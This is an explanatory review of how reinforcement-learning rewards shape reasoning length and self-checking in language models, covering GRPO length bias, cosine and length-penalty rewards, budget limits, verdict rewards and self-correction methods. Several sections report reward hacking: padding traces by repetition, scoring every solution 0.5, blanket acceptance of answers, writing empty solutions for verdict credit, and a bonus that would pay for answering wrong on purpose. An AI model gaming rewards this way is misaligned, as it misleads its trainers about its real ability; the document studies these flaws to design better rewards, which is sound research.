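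DeepSeek-R1-Zero is the best-known case of such growth. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared its answers to 500 competition problems with those of DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model it started from. Right and wrong answers had both become about eight times as long on average. DeepSeek-V3-Base already wrote phrases such as "wait" and "verify the problem" before reinforcement learning, so the growth is weaker evidence than many researchers thought that the model had learned to reflect on its work. On nearly half of the questions that Liu and colleagues examined, R1-Zero's responses with self-reflection were no more accurate than its responses without it.

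Responses can also grow longer during training because the model is returning to its earlier behavior. In *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with an outcome reward and a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. Its responses became shorter, then longer, but never longer than they had been at the start. As they grew, the model also became more like the starting model, so the penalty may have been pulling it back. Accuracy on MATH-500 still rose from 52.0% to 77.4%, without "wait" or "recheck" becoming more common.

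### Length bias in the training loss

GRPO's arithmetic contains another cause of growth. In step 4, it averages each trace's contribution over the trace's tokens, so the push on a single token is

push per token = advantage / L

where L is the number of tokens in the trace. Suppose a wrong answer has an advantage of −1. Each token bears −0.001 if the trace has 1,000 tokens, but only −0.0001 if it has 10,000. Training therefore discourages long wrong answers less per token than short ones. With right answers, the short ones get the stronger encouragement. The bias should make wrong answers longer and right answers shorter.

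Liu and colleagues show that this division doesn't belong in the calculation. They start from the policy gradient, which gives the direction in which to change the weights so that the expected reward rises. For one question, it is the average over the sampled traces of

(reward − average reward) × Σ ∇ log(probability of token)

The sum runs over all the tokens in a trace, and ∇ stands for the change in weights that would most increase each term. The formula does not divide by L or the standard deviation. The corrected method, Dr. GRPO, drops the standard deviation and replaces L with a constant. If the constant is 10,000, every token in the example gets −0.0001, and the total penalty for the long wrong answer is ten times that for the short one.

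They compared the two methods by training Qwen2.5-1.5B on competition problems. Responses grew under both as the reward rose. Under GRPO, they kept growing after the reward had nearly stopped improving, while Dr. GRPO limited this growth. Dr. GRPO also made wrong answers on the test benchmarks much shorter without lowering accuracy. Some of the growth under GRPO was therefore an artefact, but the length term may not account for all of that artefact, because the researchers removed both divisions at once. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) reports that training on right and wrong responses together produced longer outputs than training on right ones alone, as expected from the bias.

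The bias can't fully explain R1-Zero's longer answers, because its correct answers also grew eightfold in length, and the bias should have shortened those. The model might have learned to write at length on problems it failed and then done the same on problems it solved, since it can't reliably predict which it will solve. We would also expect correct answers to get longer if the extra reasoning helped.

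The same problem also occurs in open-source code for PPO, an older reinforcement-learning method than GRPO. Liu and colleagues checked five PPO programs, and all five divided by the length of the response. One was OpenRLHF, which Yeo and colleagues used for their experiments, so the growth they report may partly come from the same bias.

### Paying for length directly

The simplest way to reward length is to add it to the reward for a right answer:

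reward = C + wL

where C is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and w is the payment per token. With w = 0.0001, a wrong answer after 12,000 tokens earns 1.2, and a right one after 1,000 tokens earns 1.1. Adding 1,000 tokens pays unless it lowers accuracy by more than 10 points. This reward would therefore favour the very long traces that lowered accuracy in the forced-continuation experiments of Ghosal and colleagues.

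If length is rewarded only when the answer is right, the model can still increase its reward by padding after it has found the answer. Yeo and colleagues tried a reward of this kind, which rose from 0 for a very short right answer to 10 for one near the length limit. Traces grew rapidly, and performance on some tests fell because the model often failed to stop before the limit.

Their main proposal, the cosine reward, was meant to control growth. With a plain outcome reward, two models that they had first fine-tuned on long traces kept writing more until they filled the 16,000-token window. Accuracy fell because many traces ended without an answer. The cosine reward instead changes smoothly with length:

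reward = r_end + ½ (r_start − r_end) × (1 + cos(πL / L_max))

Here r_start is the reward for a trace of almost no length, and r_end is the reward for one just short of the limit, L_max. In one set-up, the reward for a right answer fell from 2 to 1 as the trace grew, and the reward for a wrong answer rose from −10 to 0. A trace that hit the limit received −10. These rewards were meant to encourage short solutions when the model can solve the problem and longer thinking when it can't.

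The cosine reward stabilised length and improved test scores, but it also encourages padding. Suppose extra tokens make no difference to the answer, which is right with probability p. Stretching a very short trace almost to the limit lowers the reward by 1 if the answer is right and raises it by 10 if the answer is wrong. Padding therefore raises the expected reward whenever 10(1 − p) is greater than p, that is, when p is below about 91%.

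With enough training, the model exploited this by repeating itself to lengthen its traces on hard questions, without learning to solve them. It also wrote "alternatively" less often, which suggests it was trying fewer approaches. Yeo and colleagues noticed that the pressure to write longer traces was greatest when accuracy was low, as the calculation predicts.

Their remedy was a repetition penalty. A program looks for token sequences that have already occurred in the trace, 40 tokens long in one set-up, and applies a penalty of 0.05 to every token of the repeated sequence. The penalty made traces shorter and improved test scores. It catches only exact repetition, so a model could still pad by restating the same point in different words.

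By contrast, the model used "alternatively" more often when Yeo and colleagues reduced the credit for a right answer by 1% for every token further from the end, so that a token 500 places back received less than 1% of it. The model also abandoned approaches quickly, and its accuracy on MATH-500 was 47.9%, compared with 57.8% without the reduction and 50.4% before reinforcement learning.

Researchers can easily mistake the effect of a length reward for better reasoning. *Gazal-R1* (2025) trained a medical reasoning model with a cosine reward and treated the gradual growth of the model's outputs as a sign of more thorough exploration. Since longer wrong answers received a higher reward than shorter ones, growth alone is very weak evidence of that.

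### Penalties and target lengths

Other developers penalize long responses. *Stop Overthinking* (2025), a survey of efficient reasoning, lists the Chinese model Kimi k1.5 as an early example of including a length penalty in reinforcement learning. Later designs are meant to avoid penalizing long traces on questions that need them. *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes one penalty that is more lenient on long responses and another that adjusts during training to the model's accuracy.

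*EFRame* (2025) points out that even a tiny length penalty can have a large effect under GRPO. When all the answers in a group are right, or all are wrong, their rewards differ only by length. Suppose eight wrong answers range from 1,000 to 8,000 tokens in steps of 1,000, and each token lowers the reward by 0.00001. The rewards range only from −0.01 to −0.08, but dividing by the standard deviation magnifies the differences, and the shortest wrong answer gets an advantage of +1.53. That is nearly as much as a right answer gets when two of eight are right, so the model learns to give up early on problems it can't solve.

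Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, trained a 1.5B model to write as much as the prompt requests. They added an instruction such as "Think for 1,024 tokens" to each question, with random targets between 100 and 4,000, and used the reward

reward = C − 0.0003 × |target − L|

Missing the target by 1,000 tokens costs 0.3, whether the trace is too long or too short. This version, L1-Exact, has to fill its quota even if it could solve the problem sooner. They then trained it further into L1-Max, which treats the number as a maximum:

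reward = C × clip(α × (maximum − L) + 0.5)

where α sets the strength of the penalty and "clip" keeps the second factor between 0 and 1. A right answer exactly at the maximum earns 0.5, and a shorter one earns more. A wrong answer earns nothing at any length, so the model gains nothing by padding it or by giving up early.

The table compares both versions with models without reasoning training, at similar token counts. Accuracy is in per cent, averaged over four mathematics benchmarks.

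| Comparison model | Average tokens | Its accuracy | L1-Exact | L1-Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 752 | 41.0 | 41.2 | 46.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 824 | 41.2 | 41.9 | 48.5 |
| GPT-4o | 840 | 45.6 | 42.2 | 47.8 |

L1-Max's advantage over GPT-4o can't come from writing more, but L1-Max had far more specialised training in mathematics, so the comparison doesn't show how much the length reward contributed. L1-Max often did better than L1-Exact with as few as half the tokens, which suggests that much of the text L1-Exact wrote to meet its exact target was padding.

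Both versions scored 20–25 points higher than budget forcing on the same starting model at 512 and 1,024 tokens. Budget forcing often cuts a trace off mid-derivation, whereas L1 has learned to finish within the limit. The method has since spread to larger systems. The *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes using both rewards with limits of up to 16,384 tokens.

Aggarwal and Welleck also found that words associated with checking were about twice as frequent, relative to other text, in 4,096-token outputs as in 512-token ones. The model seems to drop rechecks first when it has fewer tokens. As with "wait", the count doesn't show whether the longer traces caught more errors.

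### Training under a fixed budget

Length can influence training even when it isn't part of the reward. Traces take a lot of compute to generate, so developers usually stop them at a limit, and a trace that reaches the limit without an answer gets no reward. Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues (2026) found in *Budget Internalization* that training with such a limit changes how models reason even after the limit is removed.

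They applied GRPO to three small reasoning models on competition mathematics, with length limits well below the models' usual output length. They tested each model on 60 AIME problems with a range of token budgets, the largest being 64,000 tokens for Qwen and 16,000 for the others. The table compares the trained models with the originals. Changes in accuracy are in percentage points, averaged over three training runs, and lengths are in thousands of tokens.

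| Model | Training limit | Accuracy change at that limit | Accuracy change at largest budget | Original length | Trained length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 4k | +34.8 | −30.2 | 27.3 | 5.0 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8k | +42.4 | −24.6 | 27.3 | 6.2 |
| Gemma4-E2B | 1k | +10.9 | −24.8 | 6.9 | 1.1 |
| Gemma4-E2B | 2k | +14.8 | −20.6 | 6.9 | 1.9 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B | 1k | +23.3 | −25.4 | 6.1 | 1.0 |
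| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B | 2k | +12.6 | −13.1 | 6.1 | 2.0 |

In all 18 runs, the trained model did better than the original within its training limit and worse when both had plenty of room to write. The lengths in the table are averages at the largest budget, so the trained models could have written much more but didn't. Zavidnyi and colleagues call this budget internalization.

Part of the gain within the limit comes from finishing in time. At 8,000 tokens, the original Qwen model was still reasoning on 95% of the AIME problems, so it scored close to zero. When the researchers forced it to answer at about that point, it scored 21.7%. The model trained with an 8,000-token limit scored about 50%, so it had also learned to solve more problems within that limit.

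The researchers then tried to recover the lost accuracy by forcing the Qwen model trained with a 4k limit to continue reasoning. They removed its end-of-thinking token and final answer, then appended "Wait" up to four times under a 64,000-token limit. On AIME, this added about 2,600 tokens per trace and left accuracy unchanged. Similar amounts of extra text raised accuracy by 2.7 points on GPQA Diamond and 5.0 points on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench.

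Zavidnyi and colleagues conclude that training compressed the model's reasoning and didn't just teach it to stop early. Their test, which added "Wait" to the model's reasoning, supports this only weakly. Even with the addition, the traces averaged less than 8,000 tokens, compared with 27,000 for the original model. Adding "Wait" also does little for many models that had no such training, so its failure here doesn't show that training removed the model's ability to use a longer trace.

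The loss was much smaller on tasks that need less reasoning. When allowed 64,000 tokens, the Qwen model trained with an 8k limit scored 2.2 points below the original on GPQA Diamond and used an average of 4,560 tokens instead of 11,150. On LiveCodeBench, it scored 1.0 point lower and used an average of 8,310 tokens instead of 38,320. That would often be a good trade for users who pay by the token.

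### What the model picks up from the limit

To find the cause, the researchers repeated the 8k training of Qwen, varying one factor at a time. The next table gives the change in AIME accuracy relative to the original model, in percentage points.

| Training | At 8k tokens | At 64k tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Standard GRPO | +41.3 | −22.3 |
| Dr. GRPO's length correction | +39.3 | −23.1 |
| Extra penalty near the limit | +35.0 | −28.8 |
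| Unfinished traces left out of the loss | +29.2 | −19.1 |
| Easier problems (GSM8K) | +11.6 | −6.8 |
| Strong penalty for drifting from the original | +23.2 | −8.6 |
| Forced answer when a trace reaches the limit | −2.2 | −1.6 |

Correcting the length bias made almost no difference, so something else shortens these models' reasoning. Adding a length penalty from DAPO, a variant of GRPO, lowered accuracy at both budgets. The penalty grew over the last 512 tokens before the limit. The changes that kept most of the benefit of a large budget also lost much of the gain at 8k. Most of these versions were trained only once, and the 95% interval for each accuracy is about ±10 points, so the smaller differences may be noise.

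The effect doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. Zavidnyi and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen on two sets of its own correct traces, all at most 4,000 tokens long. In one set, the model had finished naturally within that length. In the other, it had not finished, so the researchers cut the trace, forced an answer, and kept only the cases where that answer was right. At 64,000 tokens, training on the natural traces left accuracy about the same (83.0%, compared with 78.8% for the original model), while training on the cut traces lowered it to 40.4%.

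Short examples are therefore not harmful in themselves. The cut traces taught the model to answer before its derivation was complete, because the set included only the early answers that turned out to be right. According to the paper, the two sets differ only in how the reasoning ends, but they probably also differ in difficulty, since a model tends to finish early on easy problems. Cutting some of the naturally short traces as well would separate the effect of the ending from the effect of difficulty.

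Telling a model its token limit might avoid the problem. Telling the original Qwen model that it had 4,000 tokens shortened its traces only from 27,300 to 23,400 tokens, so it would have to learn to follow such instructions. L1 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash learned to do this from prompts that specify different lengths or levels of effort. Zavidnyi and colleagues suggest training with several limits and stating the budget explicitly, but they haven't tested whether this would keep both the gains at small budgets and the benefit of large ones.

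### What each explanation implies for the reward

If meaningless tokens were enough to improve answers, rewarding length would be wasteful but otherwise harmless. The repetition under the cosine reward is evidence that they are not enough, since the added text didn't help the model solve the hard questions. If better answers depend on the content of the trace, rewarding length encourages padding, which is much easier to produce than a useful step and earns the same reward.

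If longer traces help by allowing more serial computation, a tight limit can remove steps that the answer depends on. That could explain the heavy losses on AIME and light ones on GPQA, but so could the removal of late checks or second attempts, and the researchers didn't measure which of these disappeared. Even if the added computation is what helps, the reward doesn't need to favor length. A necessary step already raises the chance of a right answer, so an outcome reward will encourage it as long as the limit leaves room for it.

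A length penalty is a problem for genuine checks because it penalizes useful and empty checks equally. Suppose a check takes 500 tokens and each token lowers the reward by 0.0003, the rate L1-Exact uses to penalize missing its target length. The check then lowers the reward by 0.15, so it is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a right answer by more than 15 percentage points. The imperfect check in the earlier example added less than 10 points at either starting accuracy, so training with this penalty would discourage it even though it helps.

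## Can a reward teach checking without teaching verbosity?

Developers can reward a model for checking well rather than rewarding or penalizing length. A program can't distinguish a real check from an empty phrase by reading it, so it has to score something the check produces. Researchers have tried scoring the model's verdict on an answer, the improvement from one attempt to the next, and the change in the chance of success after each stretch of reasoning.

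### Rewarding the right verdict

If a program knows whether an answer is right, it also knows whether the model judged that answer correctly. Liu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, But Verify*, used this in a training method called RISE. Each training step goes as follows:

1. The model writes eight solutions to each problem in a batch. A program gives each solution 1 if the answer is right, −0.5 if it is wrong and −1 if it isn't in the required format.
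2. The program puts some of the solutions into new prompts, which explain the scoring rule and ask the model for a critique and a score.
3. The model's verdict earns a reward of 1 only if its score matches the program's score.
4. The training step uses the solutions and the verdicts together.

The researchers trained each of three Qwen2.5 base models twice, once with RISE and once with the same settings but no verdicts. The table shows percentages averaged over five mathematics benchmarks. The last column, calculated from the share of problems solved, is the most the RISE model could have scored by rejecting every answer.

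| Model | Solved, no verdict training | Solved, RISE | Verdicts right, no verdict training | Verdicts right, RISE | Verdicts right if it always rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 24.0 | 24.4 | 26.8 | 74.5 | 75.6 |
| 3B | 32.5 | 33.5 | 35.8 | 74.3 | 66.5 |
| 7B | 41.7 | 42.9 | 46.6 | 69.2 | 57.1 |

Without verdict training, each model's verdicts were right only slightly more often than its answers, as we would expect if it accepted nearly every answer. RISE greatly increased verdict accuracy, but the averages exaggerate how well the 1.5B model learned to recognise errors, because it could have matched its average score by rejecting every answer. On MATH-500, it solved 54.6% of the problems and gave the right verdict 75.9% of the time, more than it could have scored by always accepting or always rejecting, so it had learned to recognise some errors. On AIME 2024, it solved 2.9% of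 the problems and its verdicts were right 85.0% of the time, while always rejecting could have scored up to 97.1%.

Better verdicts also did little for problem-solving, which improved by 0.4 to 1.2 points.

### When always saying "correct" pays

Suppose 80% of a model's answers are right. A model that calls every answer correct earns 80% of the available verdict reward and detects no errors. With p as the share of right answers, h as the detection rate and f as the false-alarm rate, the share of right verdicts is

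verdict accuracy = p(1 − f) + (1 − p)h

If 80% of a model's answers are right, a checker that catches half of the errors and wrongly flags 15% of the right answers judges 0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 78% of answers correctly. Accepting every answer without checking scores 80%, so rewarding this accuracy would favour a model that never checks over one that finds half of its mistakes.

Balanced scoring gives right and wrong answers equal weight, however common each is:

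balanced accuracy = ½(1 − f) + ½h

Always accepting, always rejecting and tossing a coin now all score 50%. The checker that catches half of all errors scores 67.5%. Any checker scores above 50% if it flags a larger share of wrong answers than of right ones. Developers can get the same effect by training on equal numbers of right and wrong answers or, in this example, by giving each verdict on a wrong answer four times the weight of a verdict on a right one.

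Models can also be too lenient when they check their own answers. *V1* (Singh, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a programming problem for which a model wrote 16 solutions, four of them correct. When the model graded each solution separately, it gave 12 of them 10 out of 10, and the program that picked the highest-scoring solution chose one that was too slow. In *Soft-SVeRL* (2026), the model's own verdicts determine the reward for its answers, so a lenient verdict reinforces a bad answer. The method subtracts a penalty based on how often the model accepts answers that fail.

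Training one model to solve and to judge creates other loopholes. Singh and colleagues had a model score two solutions side by side, on a scale that they convert to run from 0 to 1. They reward each score v, for a solution whose true value y is 0 or 1, by

reward = 1 − |v − y| if |v − y| ≤ 0.2, and 0 otherwise

and average the two rewards. Without the cut-off at 0.2, the model learned to give every solution about 0.5. That score earns half the reward whether the solution is right or wrong, so the model avoids large losses without judging anything. With the cut-off, it earns nothing.

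The other loophole was that the model could write empty solutions and collect the verdict reward for rejecting them, if training included pairs in which both solutions were wrong. Singh and colleagues therefore use only pairs with at least one right solution. This removes the incentive to write empty solutions but still gives leniency some reward, since a model that accepts every solution earns full marks when both are right and half marks when one is.

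With these precautions, training on verdicts improved the solutions themselves. Singh and colleagues trained a 4B model on programming problems with eight outputs per problem. In one version all eight were solutions, and in the other four were solutions and four were verdicts. The version with verdicts scored 2.9, 2.7 and 8.7 percentage points higher on three benchmarks, although it trained on half as many solutions.

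### Training a model only to judge

*Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) went further and gave no reward for solving problems. The models wrote solutions, and a program selected equal numbers of right and wrong ones. The models then earned a reward only for correctly judging whether each solution was right. The table compares these models with models trained only to solve problems, for the same number of steps. Accuracy is in per cent, averaged over six mathematics benchmarks.

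| Qwen2.5-Instruct model | Accuracy, trained to solve | Tokens | Accuracy, trained to judge | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 20.2 | 1,604 | 21.7 | 1,227 |
| 3B | 28.5 | 3,273 | 29.5 | 1,936 |
| 7B | 38.9 | 4,458 | 38.4 | 1,152 |

The 7B model trained only to judge was almost as accurate as the other and used about a quarter of the tokens. Verdict training did not make these models verbose.

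Chen and colleagues think the models wrote less because they had learned when a check was worthwhile. But the solutions may have stayed near their original length because nothing in the reward encouraged longer ones. The comparison may also make training to judge look better than it is, because training to solve may have achieved little on MATH-500 and so been easy to match. Chen and colleagues report that the 7B model scored 70.9% after training to solve and 74.7% after training to judge, while Liu and colleagues, who used different sampling settings, measured the untrained model at 73.8%.

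Learning to solve did improve judgement in one case, despite the paper's claim that it doesn't. When the models judged another model's solutions, training the 7B model to solve raised its verdict accuracy from 64.5% to 68.8%, and training it to judge raised its accuracy to 69.5%. Training the 1.5B model to solve made almost no difference, while training it to judge raised its accuracy from 45.6% to 62.3%.

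### Learning to verify before learning to solve

A study of competitive programming gives the clearest comparison between better checking and longer reasoning. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking*, trained a 36B model from ByteDance and tested it on 456 hard problems. During ordinary reinforcement learning, the model wrote more and solved more, and the two were related by

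accuracy ≈ a + b × log(average reasoning tokens)

A model that only learns to write more moves along this line, while learning to use its tokens better shifts the line.

Before this training, the researchers trained one version of the model to judge whether a proposed program solved a given problem. The model traced the program's execution, looked for cases where it would fail, and gave a verdict, earning 1 if the verdict was right and 0 if it was wrong. The researchers used about 160,000 programs from earlier training runs and had tested each one automatically.

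The model accepted about 96% of the correct programs throughout. The share of accepted programs that were correct rose from about 78% to 89%, and the accuracy of its verdicts reached about 89%. If all these figures come from the same test, about 70% of the programs in it were correct, and the share of incorrect programs the model caught rose from very roughly 40% to 75%. Accepting every program would have given an accuracy of about 70%, so the model had learned to detect errors.

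When the researchers then trained both versions to solve problems, the one with verification training solved more of them at the same length. At an average of about 70,000 tokens, it solved about 38% of the problems and the other solved about 33%, a difference of roughly 23 problems. The gain can't be due to longer reasoning, because both versions wrote about the same amount. Longer reasoning also helped, since the model with verification training kept improving along the same trend when the researchers raised the length limit.

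Zhang and colleagues suggest that the model had become better at evaluating its solutions internally, but they don't test this. The model also received more training, on many more programs, and may have learned useful algorithms from them. Giving the other version the same amount of ordinary training would show how much of the gain came from verification.

Chen and colleagues made a similar comparison in a smaller experiment. They trained some models for 400 steps to judge solutions and then 600 steps to solve problems, and trained others to solve problems for all 1,000 steps. Judging first changed average accuracy by +1.4, +0.6 and −0.2 points for the 1.5B, 3B and 7B models. Alternating between the two tasks worked better, with gains of 2.5, 0.9 and 1.4 points. Verification training seems to help, but the gains are small and required extra computation to generate solutions for the models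 to judge.

Even at equal length, a gain may come from better first answers rather than from the model correcting more mistakes while it reasons. Kang and colleagues found that training on traces with more rechecks mainly improved first answers. To find out whether the same happened here, the researchers would have to compare candidate answers with final answers in both versions.

### Rewarding improvement between attempts

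A more direct way to teach correction is to let the model try twice and reward it for improving. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) first tested how well Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash corrected itself without such training. After its first attempt at a competition problem, they told it there might be an error and asked it to correct any it found. Accuracy fell from 52.6% to 41.4%, because the model changed 4.6% of its answers from wrong to right but 15.8% from right to wrong.

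Fine-tuning on examples of successful corrections didn't reliably teach models to correct themselves. One version, whose training data also included right answers that stayed right, scored 55.0% on both attempts, and its second attempt neither fixed a wrong answer nor spoiled a right one. Reinforcement learning that rewards only correctness has a similar weakness, since a model can earn the full reward by improving its first attempt and then repeating it. Kumar and colleagues call this "behaviour collapse".

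Their method, SCoRe, has two stages. The first rewards the model for getting the second attempt right while keeping its first attempts close to those of the original model. This leaves mistakes to correct. The second stage rewards both attempts and adds a bonus for improvement,

bonus = α × (r₂ − r₁)

where r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a right attempt and 0 for a wrong one, and α sets the size of the bonus. Turning a wrong answer into a right one earns α, and spoiling a right answer costs α. Repeating an answer earns no bonus, however many words the model uses.

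The paper reports a 15.6-point gain in self-correction on competition mathematics. Accuracy had originally fallen by 11.2 points between the first and second attempts, so the gain implies that the second attempt now raised accuracy by about 4.4 points. Most of the gain therefore came from eliminating the original loss.

A bonus for improvement can also give the model a reason to fail at first. If the whole exchange earns the sum of both rewards and the bonus, the total is

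r₁ + r₂ + α(r₂ − r₁) = (1 − α)r₁ + (1 + α)r₂

When α is greater than 1, a right first attempt lowers the total reward. With α = 2, the total is 2 for two right answers but 3 for a wrong answer followed by a right one, so a model that can solve the problem gets the most reward by answering wrong on purpose and then correcting itself. If the reward counts only the second attempt and the bonus, any positive α has this effect. One remedy is to apply the bonus only to the tokens of the second attempt, so that a wrong first attempt is not rewarded.

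*S2R* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problem by not rewarding the difference. Its model alternates between proposing a solution and judging it, and stops when it accepts one. In one version of the training, each solution and each verdict earns +1 if it is correct and −1 if it isn't. Training compares each reward with the average for steps with the same history of successes and failures. A wrong first solution therefore counts against the model even if the model corrects it later.

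Before using these rewards, Ma and colleagues fine-tuned the model on examples of alternating in this way. About 3,100 examples raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 from 51.0% to 81.6%. That gain came before the rewards, so it isn't evidence for them. When the same model was fine-tuned instead on a similar number of long reasoning traces from a stronger model, it scored 80.2%, or about seven fewer problems, so the examples of checking and correcting were hardly better than those traces.

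### Rewarding progress within a trace

Both of these methods need the model to produce separate attempts. Qu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, reward progress within a single trace. They divide the trace into stretches, which usually end where the model writes a word such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", and measure how each stretch changes the chance of a right answer:

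progress = chance of a right answer after the stretch − chance before it

To estimate these chances, the program interrupts the model, tells it that time is up and makes it answer. One version of the method samples 20 answers at each point. The program then adds the progress, multiplied by a constant, to the ordinary outcome reward.

Suppose the chance of success is 0.2 at the start and then 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9 after three stretches of reasoning. The progress made in each stretch is +0.3, −0.1 and +0.5, which adds up to 0.7, the difference between the final chance and the initial one. The intermediate values always cancel, so the model gains nothing overall by writing something misleading and then correcting it. Padding that leaves the chance unchanged also earns nothing.

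A check's average progress equals the accuracy gain in the earlier formula for when a check helps. Rewarding progress therefore credits a check for the errors it corrects and penalizes it for the right answers it turns wrong. But it rewards a useful derivation step in the same way, so it teaches the model to make its tokens useful without specifically teaching it to check. It also gives little credit to a genuine check that confirms a right answer.

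The table compares average accuracy, in per cent, on five mathematics benchmarks after training two 1.5B reasoning models. "Outcome reward" is ordinary GRPO training.

| Starting model | Before | Outcome reward | Outcome reward with length penalty | Progress reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 54.5 | 55.0 | 50.8 | 55.9 |
| R1-distilled 1.5B | 44.9 | 46.0 | not reported | 47.1 |

Qu and colleagues correctly describe the gains as two to three times those from outcome rewards alone, but the difference is only about one point in each case. The length results are more useful here. Responses on the training problems averaged around 5,000 tokens with either reward and were slightly shorter with the progress reward. The length penalty shortened them more but lowered accuracy by 3.7 points.

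The estimates depend on how well the model answers when the program interrupts it. A stretch of reasoning that begins a promising new approach may temporarily make the forced answer worse, and would then count as a loss. The researchers leave open whether another way of estimating the chance of success would work better.

### Testing whether the model has learned to check

None of these methods rewards particular words. If a response earned a bonus for including "let me check", the model could get the bonus by adding the phrase to every response, whether or not it checked anything.

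Liu and colleagues counted words such as "verify" and "recheck" to measure the effect of RISE. The share of responses containing them rose by about one percentage point in the two larger models and hardly at all in the smallest. In one example, a model without verdict training was asked to find the smallest positive multiple of 30 whose only digits are 0 and 2, and proposed 222. It wrote "Let's verify", confirmed that 222 is even and that its digits add up to a multiple of 3, and accepted it. These tests only establish that 222 is a multiple of 6, and it isn't a multiple of 30. A reward for the phrase would have encouraged this check as much as a sound one.

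Planting errors is a better test if researchers also measure false alarms on correct text, as Kou and colleagues did with d′. Chen and colleagues did part of this by having GPT-4.1 insert mistakes into the beginnings of solutions to 1,545 problems, then having their models continue. The model trained to judge reached the right answer much more often than the model trained to solve. But they don't describe a matching set of beginnings without mistakes, so we don't know how often the judging model would have rejected correct work. It could also have succeeded by ignoring the beginning and starting again.

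Kumar and colleagues counted the answers that changed from wrong to right and from right to wrong. These counts matter for any reward based on improvement, because accuracy on the second attempt can rise simply because the model has stopped changing its answers. Fine-tuning on pairs of wrong and right solutions mostly made the model change fewer answers. The share changed from wrong to right rose only from 4.6% to 5.4%, while the share changed from right to wrong fell from 15.8% to 3.6%.

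To rule out verbosity, researchers also have to compare accuracy at the same length. Zhang and colleagues did this with their curves. Qu and colleagues compared models on AIME 2025 at equal token budgets up to 16,384, then extended the traces to 32,768 with budget forcing. They averaged accuracy over all lengths up to each budget, and the model trained with the progress reward scored highest throughout. This shows that its tokens were more useful, but not that it used them for checking. A reward has taught checking only if the model also detects more planted errors without raising more false alarms.

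### What a check costs

A reward can ignore length, but the model still has to use tokens for its checks. After training with RISE, the model correctly answered the multiple-of-30 question with 2220. It verified that the number ends in 0 and that its digits add up to 6, then concluded that it was the smallest such number. The two tests confirm with few tokens that 2220 is a multiple of 30, but they don't show that it's the smallest. To check that, the model would have to rule out every smaller candidate, which is most of the original problem.

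Ma and colleagues found that existing models usually verify an answer by solving the problem again and comparing the results, which can take as many tokens as the first solution. To teach a different approach, they asked models to check answers without solving the problem again and removed the examples that didn't follow this instruction. Such a check can be shorter and is less likely to repeat the same mistake, but not every problem has one.

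Rewarding verdicts can itself make checks longer when longer checks are more accurate. After Zhang and colleagues' verification training, the model used about 10,000 tokens per verdict, because finding a subtle error in a program took that much work. Their final system runs 16 parallel attempts, each with up to 16 rounds of writing, checking and revising a program. It solves about as many problems as the underlying model solves at least once in 16 tries. It uses an average of 7.6 million tokens per problem, several times as many as 16 ordinary answers of 70,000 tokens each.
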